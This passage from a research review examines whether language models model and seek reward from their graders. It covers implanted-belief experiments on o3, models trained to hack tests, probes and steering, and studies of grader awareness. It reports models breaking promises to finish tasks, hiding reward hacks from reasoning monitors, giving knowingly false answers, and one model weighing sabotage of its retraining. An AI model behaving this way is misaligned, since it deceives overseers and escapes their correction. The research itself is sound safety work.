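The user-pleasing model did worse on the other three sets of coding tasks. Its average gap there leaned slightly towards the grader, which would suggest that it cared more about graders than about users. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so the training to please users had to overcome that, and direct questions showed that this training had worked least well. It still moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks.

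This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the check can't confirm that zero on the scale is in the right place. The check does show that the gap moves in the right direction when a model's loyalty changes, so a comparison between two versions of a model is more reliable than the sign of a single gap. The comparison also avoids most of the problem of persuasive documents, since both versions read the same ones.

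### Breaking a promise to finish the task

Using a comprehension does no harm, so the researchers also ran a version about honesty. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both then faced a task that they couldn't finish without a restricted file-editing tool. A supervisor would grant access rights only if the model promised never to use the tool, so finishing the task required breaking the promise.

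| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the formula gives:

Δ = ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2

The change of beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68. For the early checkpoint it roughly doubled them.

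In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint remembered reading that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, but then reasoned that the grader runs tests, that these would fail, and that its work is usually graded on passing them. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. The same pattern appeared in Log Falsification, a test where a model has to report readings that break a limit. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

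After reading that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time. This was close to its baseline, the rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below the baseline, even though in one set the grader rewarded breaking promises.

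Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty more prominent to the model because they discuss it so much. This effect shifts both copies about equally, so it largely cancels out of the gap between them. To explain the late checkpoint's results, it would have to be about as strong as the effect of the grader's preference (2.1 in log-odds each), so that the two cancel in one copy and add up to 4.2 in the other. Alternatively, the late checkpoint may already have believed that graders reward completion, in which case one set of documents added nothing new. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

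### Whether the tendency grows with training

The evidence about growth comes from the coding habits, which the researchers tested on four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They finetuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairings of authorities, three habits and two directions. Each model wrote code for 14 evaluations, and the researchers scored only the style of the code. Ten of the evaluations placed the coding inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor.

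Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose during training, whether the grader's opponent was users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less. For each pairing, the researchers calculated the probability that the late checkpoint's gap was larger than the early one's:

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against European law |
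|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken Promises Coding | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic Coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures overstate the certainty. They account for chance in which answers the researchers sampled, but each answer rate comes from a single finetuned model, and finetuning again might have given a different rate. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within six points of one another. That is reassuring, although any two of the five document sets shared more than four-fifths of their documents. The weak results on Agentic Coding, a set of programming exercises that the model works through with tools, also matter because such exercises are closer to how people use these models than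 one-off questions are.

Better memory is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Every checkpoint could say what the grader preferred when the researchers asked directly, but the models seldom mentioned it while coding. In the ten evaluations with ethical conflicts, the early checkpoint mentioned any of the implanted preferences in about 1 percent of even the longest stretches of reasoning, and the late checkpoint did so in about 11 percent. So the gap may have grown because later checkpoints remembered the documents more often while they worked.

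To test this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers in which the model's reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers in each of those ten evaluations, and none in several of them.

Correcting for memory may also remove some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure, because a model that focuses on an authority seems to remember facts about that authority best. When the models recalled a preference while coding, it was nearly always the grader's. The version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to please the leadership showed a similar bias. It could name the European law's preference every time after reading the documents about the law alone, but only 27 percent of the time after reading the opposed documents.

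The prompt-based test, by contrast, showed no consistent rise in reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the prompts, partly because they expected a rise and the document-based test showed one. This reasoning is a little circular. Their better argument is that the prompt-based test puts a suspicious note where the model can see it, whereas the document-based test contains no such note. The o3 checkpoints tend to side with the grader in both tests, so that finding is more secure than the rise in reward-seeking.

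### Models trained to reward-hack

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained by RL on coding tasks where they could edit the tests. Both had learned to pass by changing the test files. If the training had taught them only to do this, it should not have affected whether they used comprehensions or for-loops.

On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, another model with published weights, it rose from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression, formed before the measurements, that the gpt-oss-120b version had internalised its training more than the Kimi version had. The Kimi result is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little influence on Kimi's behaviour.

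This is some of the best evidence against the view that a flawed grader produces only a collection of habits. The documents never mentioned the exploits, which had nothing to do with coding style. Yet after learning to exploit tests, the models became more responsive to graders' preferences in general. Better memory of the documents is a less likely explanation, at least for gpt-oss-120b, because both the original model and the reward hacker could name the grader's preference about 95 percent of the time or more when asked.

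### What follows for representing reward

In these settings, the late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about its grader affected its behaviour and were distinct from its beliefs about what users and developers wanted. These experiments directly test for the third grade of representation, a model of the grader that affects behaviour, without relying on the checkpoint's written reasoning.

This doesn't show that o3 needed these beliefs to earn its reward. The researchers changed the beliefs after RL and measured coding style and honesty, not how much the beliefs had contributed to reward during training. Another policy might have reached the same score through habits alone. To find out whether the beliefs contributed, someone would have to stop a model from using them on its training tasks and see whether its score fell.

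The results on coding style could also come from a model that simply wanted to write good code. In the sample documents, the grader treats comprehensions as a mark of expert programming, so such a model might trust the grader's judgement over that of users. It would then be using the grader as evidence about quality, as de Font-Reaulx suggests that people use reward as evidence of value. Højmark and colleagues propose an experiment in which the grader's preferences conflict with PEP 8, the official style guide for Python. They propose it for a different reason and had not run it, but it would help test this explanation. The honesty experiment is less open to this explanation, since it is hard to see how a broken promise could count as better work.

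All the o3 results come from one training run, before safety training and mostly on short tasks. Safety training might weaken the tendency to favour the grader, or only change what the model believes its graders want. The original gpt-oss-120b, a released model, favoured the grader by 33 points, so the tendency isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints.

### Side effects and shallow beliefs

The method relies on the documents changing one belief and nothing else in the model. The researchers didn't check this broadly, and their own results give some reason for doubt. Before finetuning on the documents, the three models with known loyalties acted on the intended authority's wishes in 67 to 72 percent of test cases. Afterwards they did so in 37 to 46 percent. They still favoured the intended authority over the others, but the finetuning had weakened the tendency that the researchers wanted to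 measure. It also made some models produce garbled answers, which the researchers discarded. They found that including those answers didn't change the trend in o3.

Sutradhar and Roger report another side effect. After ordinary finetuning on documents about a single false fact, their small model was worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Their alternative is to train one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, so that the model learns to believe whatever appears there. This preserved most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. It could also make experiments like the one on o3 much cheaper, because researchers wouldn't need a new model for every belief. So far, though, the model abandons beliefs produced this way more easily when a user challenges them.

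A model can also appear to hold a belief more deeply than it does. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate. They then used RL to teach the model to reward-hack, expecting that the belief might stop the hacking from spreading into other kinds of misbehaviour. The model instead misbehaved more widely than reward-hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. Presenting the same idea in the prompt during RL did prevent the spread.

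Jose and Stastny suggest that documents are better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones. If so, the coding habits are a good choice, because o3 probably had no firm view on whether its grader liked double quotes. A belief that the grader prefers honesty to completion is a riskier choice, since it may contradict what the model learned in RL. The fall to 9 percent shows that those documents had a strong effect, but they may not have worked only by changing the model's belief about the grader.

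A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. With an unfamiliar model, a gap near zero could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't remember the documents while working, and forgetting seems more likely on long, complicated tasks. More capable models might also notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of this and found one, in which a reward hacker considered that the information about its grader might be a red herring. The search would have missed a model that had doubts but didn't write them down.

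### Reward as an end or as a means

Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, because a model with either motive would break the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion. The experiment also wouldn't distinguish these motives from the related ones that Redwood Research describes, such as wanting each action reinforced or wanting developers to deploy the model.

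The published experiments vary only what the grader prefers. Invented documents that also changed what the model believes its scores are used for might separate some of these motives. Suppose a model came to believe that nobody would use its scores to train it or to decide on its release. It should still do what the grader rewards if it wanted the score itself, but it would have no reason to if it wanted high scores only to avoid retraining or to be deployed.

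## Looking for reward and graders inside the network

A language model can take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues ran two o3 checkpoints on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but their final action targeted a grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the final action targeted a grader with no written reasoning about one.

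Training can widen this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent rarer over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

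Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of which it didn't mention. The hacks it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80, but a developer who counted hacking vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

When a model hacks its reward without mentioning it in the transcript, it may still be thinking about its grader but have stopped writing about it, or it may be acting from a habit that no longer requires thinking about a grader. The transcripts look the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the model's activations to tell them apart.

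### What probes and steering can establish

The simplest way to build a probe is to collect activations from texts in which a concept is present and from similar texts in which it is absent, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h when present) − mean(h when absent)

Here h is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point in the text, and v is a direction in the space of such lists. The further a new h lies along v, the more strongly the probe indicates the concept. If this works on new texts, the concept is decodable, which is the lowest of the four grades of representation. But v also reflects anything else that differed between the two sets of texts.

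Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They used transcripts of coding tasks with deliberately garbled tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. They built one direction from passages in which the model decided to cheat and another from passages in which it declined to, comparing each with the rest of the same transcript. The cosine between the two directions was 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, so they partly aligned even though the decisions were opposite. Both kinds of passage tend to come late in the model's reasoning, just before it acts, so a probe built from the cheating passages alone would have partly detected that the model was about to act, whether or not it had decided to cheat.

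Subtracting one direction from the other removed what they shared. The remaining direction promoted words including "trick" and "disguised". This suggests that the network represents something about cheating, but a model can represent that it is using a trick without representing reward.

Steering tests whether the network uses what a probe finds. The usual method adds a multiple of the direction to every activation, or subtracts it:

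h ← h + s·v

If the behaviour changes, something along v was affecting it. Meek and colleagues also used a gentler version, called capping. With v scaled to length 1 and p as the amount of v in the activation, capping subtracts only the excess over a threshold τ:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ)·v

Most of the model's reasoning stays below the threshold and passes through unchanged. The interventions reduced reward hacking without a correspondingly large loss of ability, and directions from the coding tasks also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language. The network therefore used this information about hacking, but these results don't show whether it used any information about reward.

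Steering can push activations to values that never occur naturally, and behaviour may then change because the network no longer works properly. A fair test needs a comparison with steering equally strongly along an unrelated direction.

### Signals for reward and value

Luke Marks and colleagues (2023) did early work on reward itself in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They studied models after RL on feedback, training probes to estimate the feedback a text would have received from a model's activations, and compared the estimates with the real feedback. This tests whether reward can be decoded from the activations, but it can't separate reward from whatever earned it. If a model was rewarded for cheerful text, a probe that detects cheerfulness would predict the reward very well.

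Their probes worked on activations that a *sparse autoencoder* had first broken down into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training pushes nearly all the amounts f towards zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Each direction is called a *feature*. Researchers, or another language model, look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it stands for. The guess can be wrong, and the list may have no feature for a concept that the network uses.

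Demircan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific signal in a Llama model. Many RL algorithms learn from the *prediction error*, the difference between what happened and what the algorithm expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimated value of the current state, r is the reward just received and V(s′) is the value of the next state. If γ is 1 and an agent that expected 4 points in total receives 1 and now expects 5 more, the error is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2, so the agent should raise its estimate for the state it started from.

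The Llama model played simple games through its prompt, which listed its earlier moves and the rewards for them. Its weights never changed. Demircan and colleagues found features that tracked the prediction error, and interfering with them disrupted the model's learning within the prompt. This result meets the second grade, *used*. It also fits the two-button task, where a policy has to track reward because nothing else reveals which button is rewarded. However, the rewards were numbers in a prompt, and the experiment didn't involve whatever had graded the model in training.

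*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and assigns these functions to particular neurons. The researchers used probes and removed neurons to see which ones the probes depended on. They identified a small set of "value neurons" and another set that encodes prediction errors, which they call dopamine neurons. The positions of the value neurons carried over across datasets and models. Interventions tied these neurons specifically to the reward signal, which also supports the second grade.

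The word "value" needs some care here. The study also uses the value neurons as a cheap measure of how confident a model is in its answer. If a reward of 1 goes to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, the expected reward is exactly the probability of being correct:

V = 1 × P(correct) + 0 × P(wrong) = P(correct)

A neuron that tracks value on such problems could equally be tracking confidence, which a model needs for many purposes unrelated to scoring. The two would differ on a problem with a known mistake in its answer key, because a model that detected the mistake should have high confidence in the right answer but predict little reward for it.

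### Finding knowledge of a grader that researchers had planted

None of this work involves a model of the grader. To check whether their tools could find one, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a language model that had one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters. One of these biases was giving recipes higher scores when they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of the biases but not others.

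The model also exploited the biases it had only read about. No reward had strengthened those behaviours, so they can't be habits learned in RL. The model was using a belief about what reward models prefer, which puts it at the third grade, *grader modelled*. Højmark and colleagues cite this study as closely related to their method.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Some of the auditors used a sparse autoencoder and found features related to reward models' biases. But the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing those biases. If a model learned its grader's preferences during ordinary RL, there would be no such documents to find.

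The audit shows that a sparse autoencoder can detect knowledge of a grader when researchers have put a lot of it into the model. Anthropic later had less success detecting awareness that arose during training.

### Grader awareness in a version of Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) includes a study of *grader awareness* in coding environments, the tasks used to train the model to write code. Anthropic ran the study on another version of the model and warns that this version differs from the final Mythos 5 in important ways that could significantly change the results.

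The main tool was the *natural language autoencoder*, which compresses an activation into a description in ordinary words. It learns to do this by rebuilding the activation from the description. Researchers can read the output directly instead of guessing what each feature means, but the description can contain invented details.

In one example from the system card, Mythos 5 was working in a folder whose version history contained the finished solution to its task. The task didn't forbid looking at it. Its reasoning described the task as graded, and the model used the solution, justifying one choice partly by calling the name "reasonably concise". Its final report didn't mention the solution. Where the model justified its choice, the autoencoder described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice, "not just 'matching the grader'".

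That description goes well beyond the text and warrants caution. In another transcript, Mythos 5 calmly declined to agree to a kind of retraining but said it wouldn't resist, while the autoencoder described it as weighing sabotage. Anthropic cautioned against taking this as the model's real stance. The whole conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the autoencoder might have produced such phrases regardless of the model's attitude.

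For the coding study, Anthropic divided grader awareness into two kinds. Awareness is *nominal* if the activations suggest only that a grader exists, and *exploitative* if the model appears to be considering how the grader will interpret what it does. If the descriptions are right, nominal awareness shows only that the grader is decodable. Exploitative awareness would be evidence of the third grade, provided that it affects what the model does.

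The measurement worked as follows:

1. Pick 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's own text in an episode.
2. Have the autoencoder describe the activation at each one.
3. Judge whether any description indicates awareness of a grader.
4. Give a Claude model the transcript, a summary of the environment and the suspicious descriptions, and have it decide whether the episode shows awareness that the model never put into writing, and of which kind.

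The final step is needed because even a low error rate adds up over 50 samples. If the autoencoder wrongly mentioned a grader for one token in a hundred, about 40 percent of episodes would contain at least one such mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40). Conversely, if a thought about the grader occupied 1 percent of an episode, all 50 samples would miss it about 60 percent of the time. Comparing rates between environments is therefore safer than relying on any single rate.

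Anthropic sorted its coding environments by how likely they were to encourage a model to exploit a language-model grader. Grader awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only in the high-risk ones. Most awareness was nominal, and the model almost never put any of it into words.

We would expect this pattern if models learn about graders when doing so increases their reward. When a program checks whether code works, a model with a working solution gains little from knowing more about the program. But if a judge also scores how the model behaves, the model may be able to raise its score through flattery. However, Anthropic sorted the environments by their prompts and objectives rather than assigning them at random, so something else about the high-risk prompts could explain the pattern.

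To check the autoencoder, the researchers built probes from pairs of short sentences. In each pair, one sentence described the assistant simply writing code, and the other described it writing code in a training episode, in some versions with a grader who would judge the code's correctness or style. The probes gave higher readings in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, in the episodes that the autoencoder had marked as grader-aware. The second comparison is more useful because it holds the type of environment fixed.

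Sparse autoencoders failed to reveal grader awareness. The researchers suspect either that their autoencoders lacked suitable features or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate. Grader awareness combines the ideas that someone will score the output, that the scorer is a language model, and that style affects the score. A sparse autoencoder might have separate features for being tested, for language models and for style, each of which also responds to a lot of unrelated text. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the awareness was absent, and would have misled anyone who had tried only sparse autoencoders.

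### How grader awareness changed with training

Anthropic repeated the measurements on snapshots from different points in training. In the high-risk environments, both nominal and exploitative awareness increased, but nominal awareness increased more. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning for references to instructions or guidelines that the task didn't contain. It also flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the autoencoder did.

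The rise matches the growth of written metagaming in o3. Greater willingness to write such thoughts down can't explain the rise, because it also appeared in activations at points where the model wrote nothing about graders. Still, most of the growth was in the passive belief that a grader exists, which a policy can hold without acting on it.

Højmark and colleagues report similar evidence from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of its activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes in which the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded appears to have only modest effects on its behaviour. The 5 percent figure shows that grader awareness could be decoded from the activations, but it can't be compared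 directly with the Mythos results because the models and methods were different.

### Turning grader awareness down

The experiment on o3's beliefs left open whether a model's beliefs about its grader contribute to its reward on its training tasks. Anthropic tested this in a version of Mythos 5 by suppressing grader awareness while the model worked in a random sample of the high-risk environments.

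The researchers made three steering directions, each the difference between a plain sentence about the assistant writing code and a longer one. The longer sentences had it:

- working in a training environment where it would be graded
- exploiting a language model that judged it
- using a style that explicitly exploited such a judge

They steered against these directions at every layer of the network, weakly enough that output quality hardly suffered. As a control, they made a direction from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

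They then counted three habits in the text the model addressed to users: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. Steering against grader awareness made these habits less common and lowered the model's *behavioural reward*, the part of the reward that depends on judging how the model behaves. The most narrowly targeted direction lowered this reward the most.

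So part of this model's reward in some of its training environments depended on activations along these directions. This is direct evidence of the second grade, because suppressing the information changed both the behaviour and the score. It is also fairly good evidence of the third grade, because the suppressed information was about being graded, not about the code, and the habits it supported look like attempts to impress a judge.

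Steering affected only a narrow part of the reward. It mostly changed how the model presented its work, and had less effect on the content or implementation of its solutions. The experiment gives no reason to think that writing working code depended on grader awareness. It also does not show that the model needed grader awareness to earn the behavioural reward, since a model that flagged judgement calls purely out of habit could earn the same reward.

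The directions may also have encoded more than grader awareness. The longer sentence in the narrowest pair mentions style, and all three habits are matters of style. Steering against that pair's direction might therefore have made the model's output less polished regardless of who was reading. The control direction, which was about trains, can't rule this out. A better control would contrast writing code with writing code in a polished style, with no judge in either sentence. The broadest direction is less open to this objection because its pair mentions only training and grading.

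Anthropic also examined transcripts of the model's coding work inside the company, outside training, and found little grader awareness, so the model was responding to something specific to the training environments. The researchers then edited training prompts to look more like real use, adding more realistic user requests and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became rarer and the training reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly.

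If grader awareness alone had driven the habits, reducing it modestly should have changed them only modestly. Some of the change probably came from other cues in the prompts, which suggests that the policy relies partly on a model of the grader and partly on habits tied to how the training tasks look. Anthropic similarly concludes that factors other than grader awareness affect the difference between training and deployment.

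The researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour when they suppressed grader awareness. They didn't test whether awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit its tasks in general. They point out that testing this would require steering the model towards grader awareness instead and looking for more exploitative behaviour.

### Steering towards an automated grader

An experiment from September 2026 comes close to this, but with a different direction and a smaller model. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that a script would check its answer and in the other that a person would evaluate it. They averaged the differences in activations and added the result at a single layer while the model worked. The same group had earlier proposed that RL gives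 a model different personas for different contexts.

Steering towards the script made Qwen more likely to kill a fictional man named Kyle and to carry out corporate espionage in two tests of misaligned behaviour. In text-based adventure games, the same steering made it seek more power and do more physical harm, but deceive and manipulate less. Steering towards the human evaluator had the opposite effects. Steering made no significant difference to success on hard coding tasks with hidden tests.

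The truthfulness results bear most directly on how Qwen represents its grader. When steered towards the script, the model more often gave a false answer after identifying the correct one in its reasoning. It noted that the question looked like trivia, inferred that trivia tests often treat a common misconception as the right answer, and gave the misconception. Its belief about the grader was separate from its belief about the truth, and it acted on its belief about the grader, which was wrong. A representation that can be mistaken in this way meets Harding's most demanding criterion, though the evidence for this step is again the model's written reasoning.

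A commenter pointed out that the original prompts changed both who was evaluating the answer and whether the evaluation was about correctness or overall quality. The commenter rebuilt the direction from prompts that varied each separately, and found that it was a roughly even mixture of the two. It had almost nothing in common with a direction for merely mentioning that grading would happen. So this experiment changed what the model represented about the *kind* of grading without increasing grader awareness itself, and the test that Anthropic described had still not been done.

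The commenter then steered with each part alone, and with a random direction of the same strength:

| Direction | Rate of killing (−0.3 / +0.3) | Rate of leaking (−0.3 / +0.3) | Reward-hacking gap (−0.3 / +0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: script against human | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 |
| Machine against human only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 |
| Correctness against quality only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 |
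| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 |

The two numbers in each cell are for steering at the same strength in opposite directions. In the first two rows, positive steering is towards a machine evaluator. The last column covers tasks with an explicit grading instruction and measures how far the model satisfied that instruction at the expense of a good answer.

The random direction cut leaking from 94 to 48 percent, almost as much as the original direction did. Some of the effect in that scenario may therefore come from disturbing the network rather than from anything related to graders. With only one random direction for comparison, it is hard to know how much.

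The reward-hacking gap gives a clearer result. The random direction barely affected it, while the machine-against-human part alone moved it from 8 to 30, almost as much as the original direction did. Whether Qwen favoured the grading instruction over a good answer seems to have depended on information about what kind of thing was evaluating it. That supports the second grade and is suggestive of the third. However, about half of the original direction's content may be a general distinction between machines and people, since it had a cosine of 0.54 with a direction built from prompts in which a program or a person would only store the answer, not judge it. A model that behaves more mechanically whenever a machine is involved might show the same change without representing a grader.

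The researchers considered a similar alternative to their persona account, in which steering might have given the model information about which behaviour its grader was likely to reward. That would explain why the model followed grading instructions more closely, but it is unclear why an automated grader would reward killing Kyle. Some results don't fit either account well. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, Qwen cheated more when steered towards the human evaluator. It usually explained to the user at length what it had done and why, as though someone would read the explanation.
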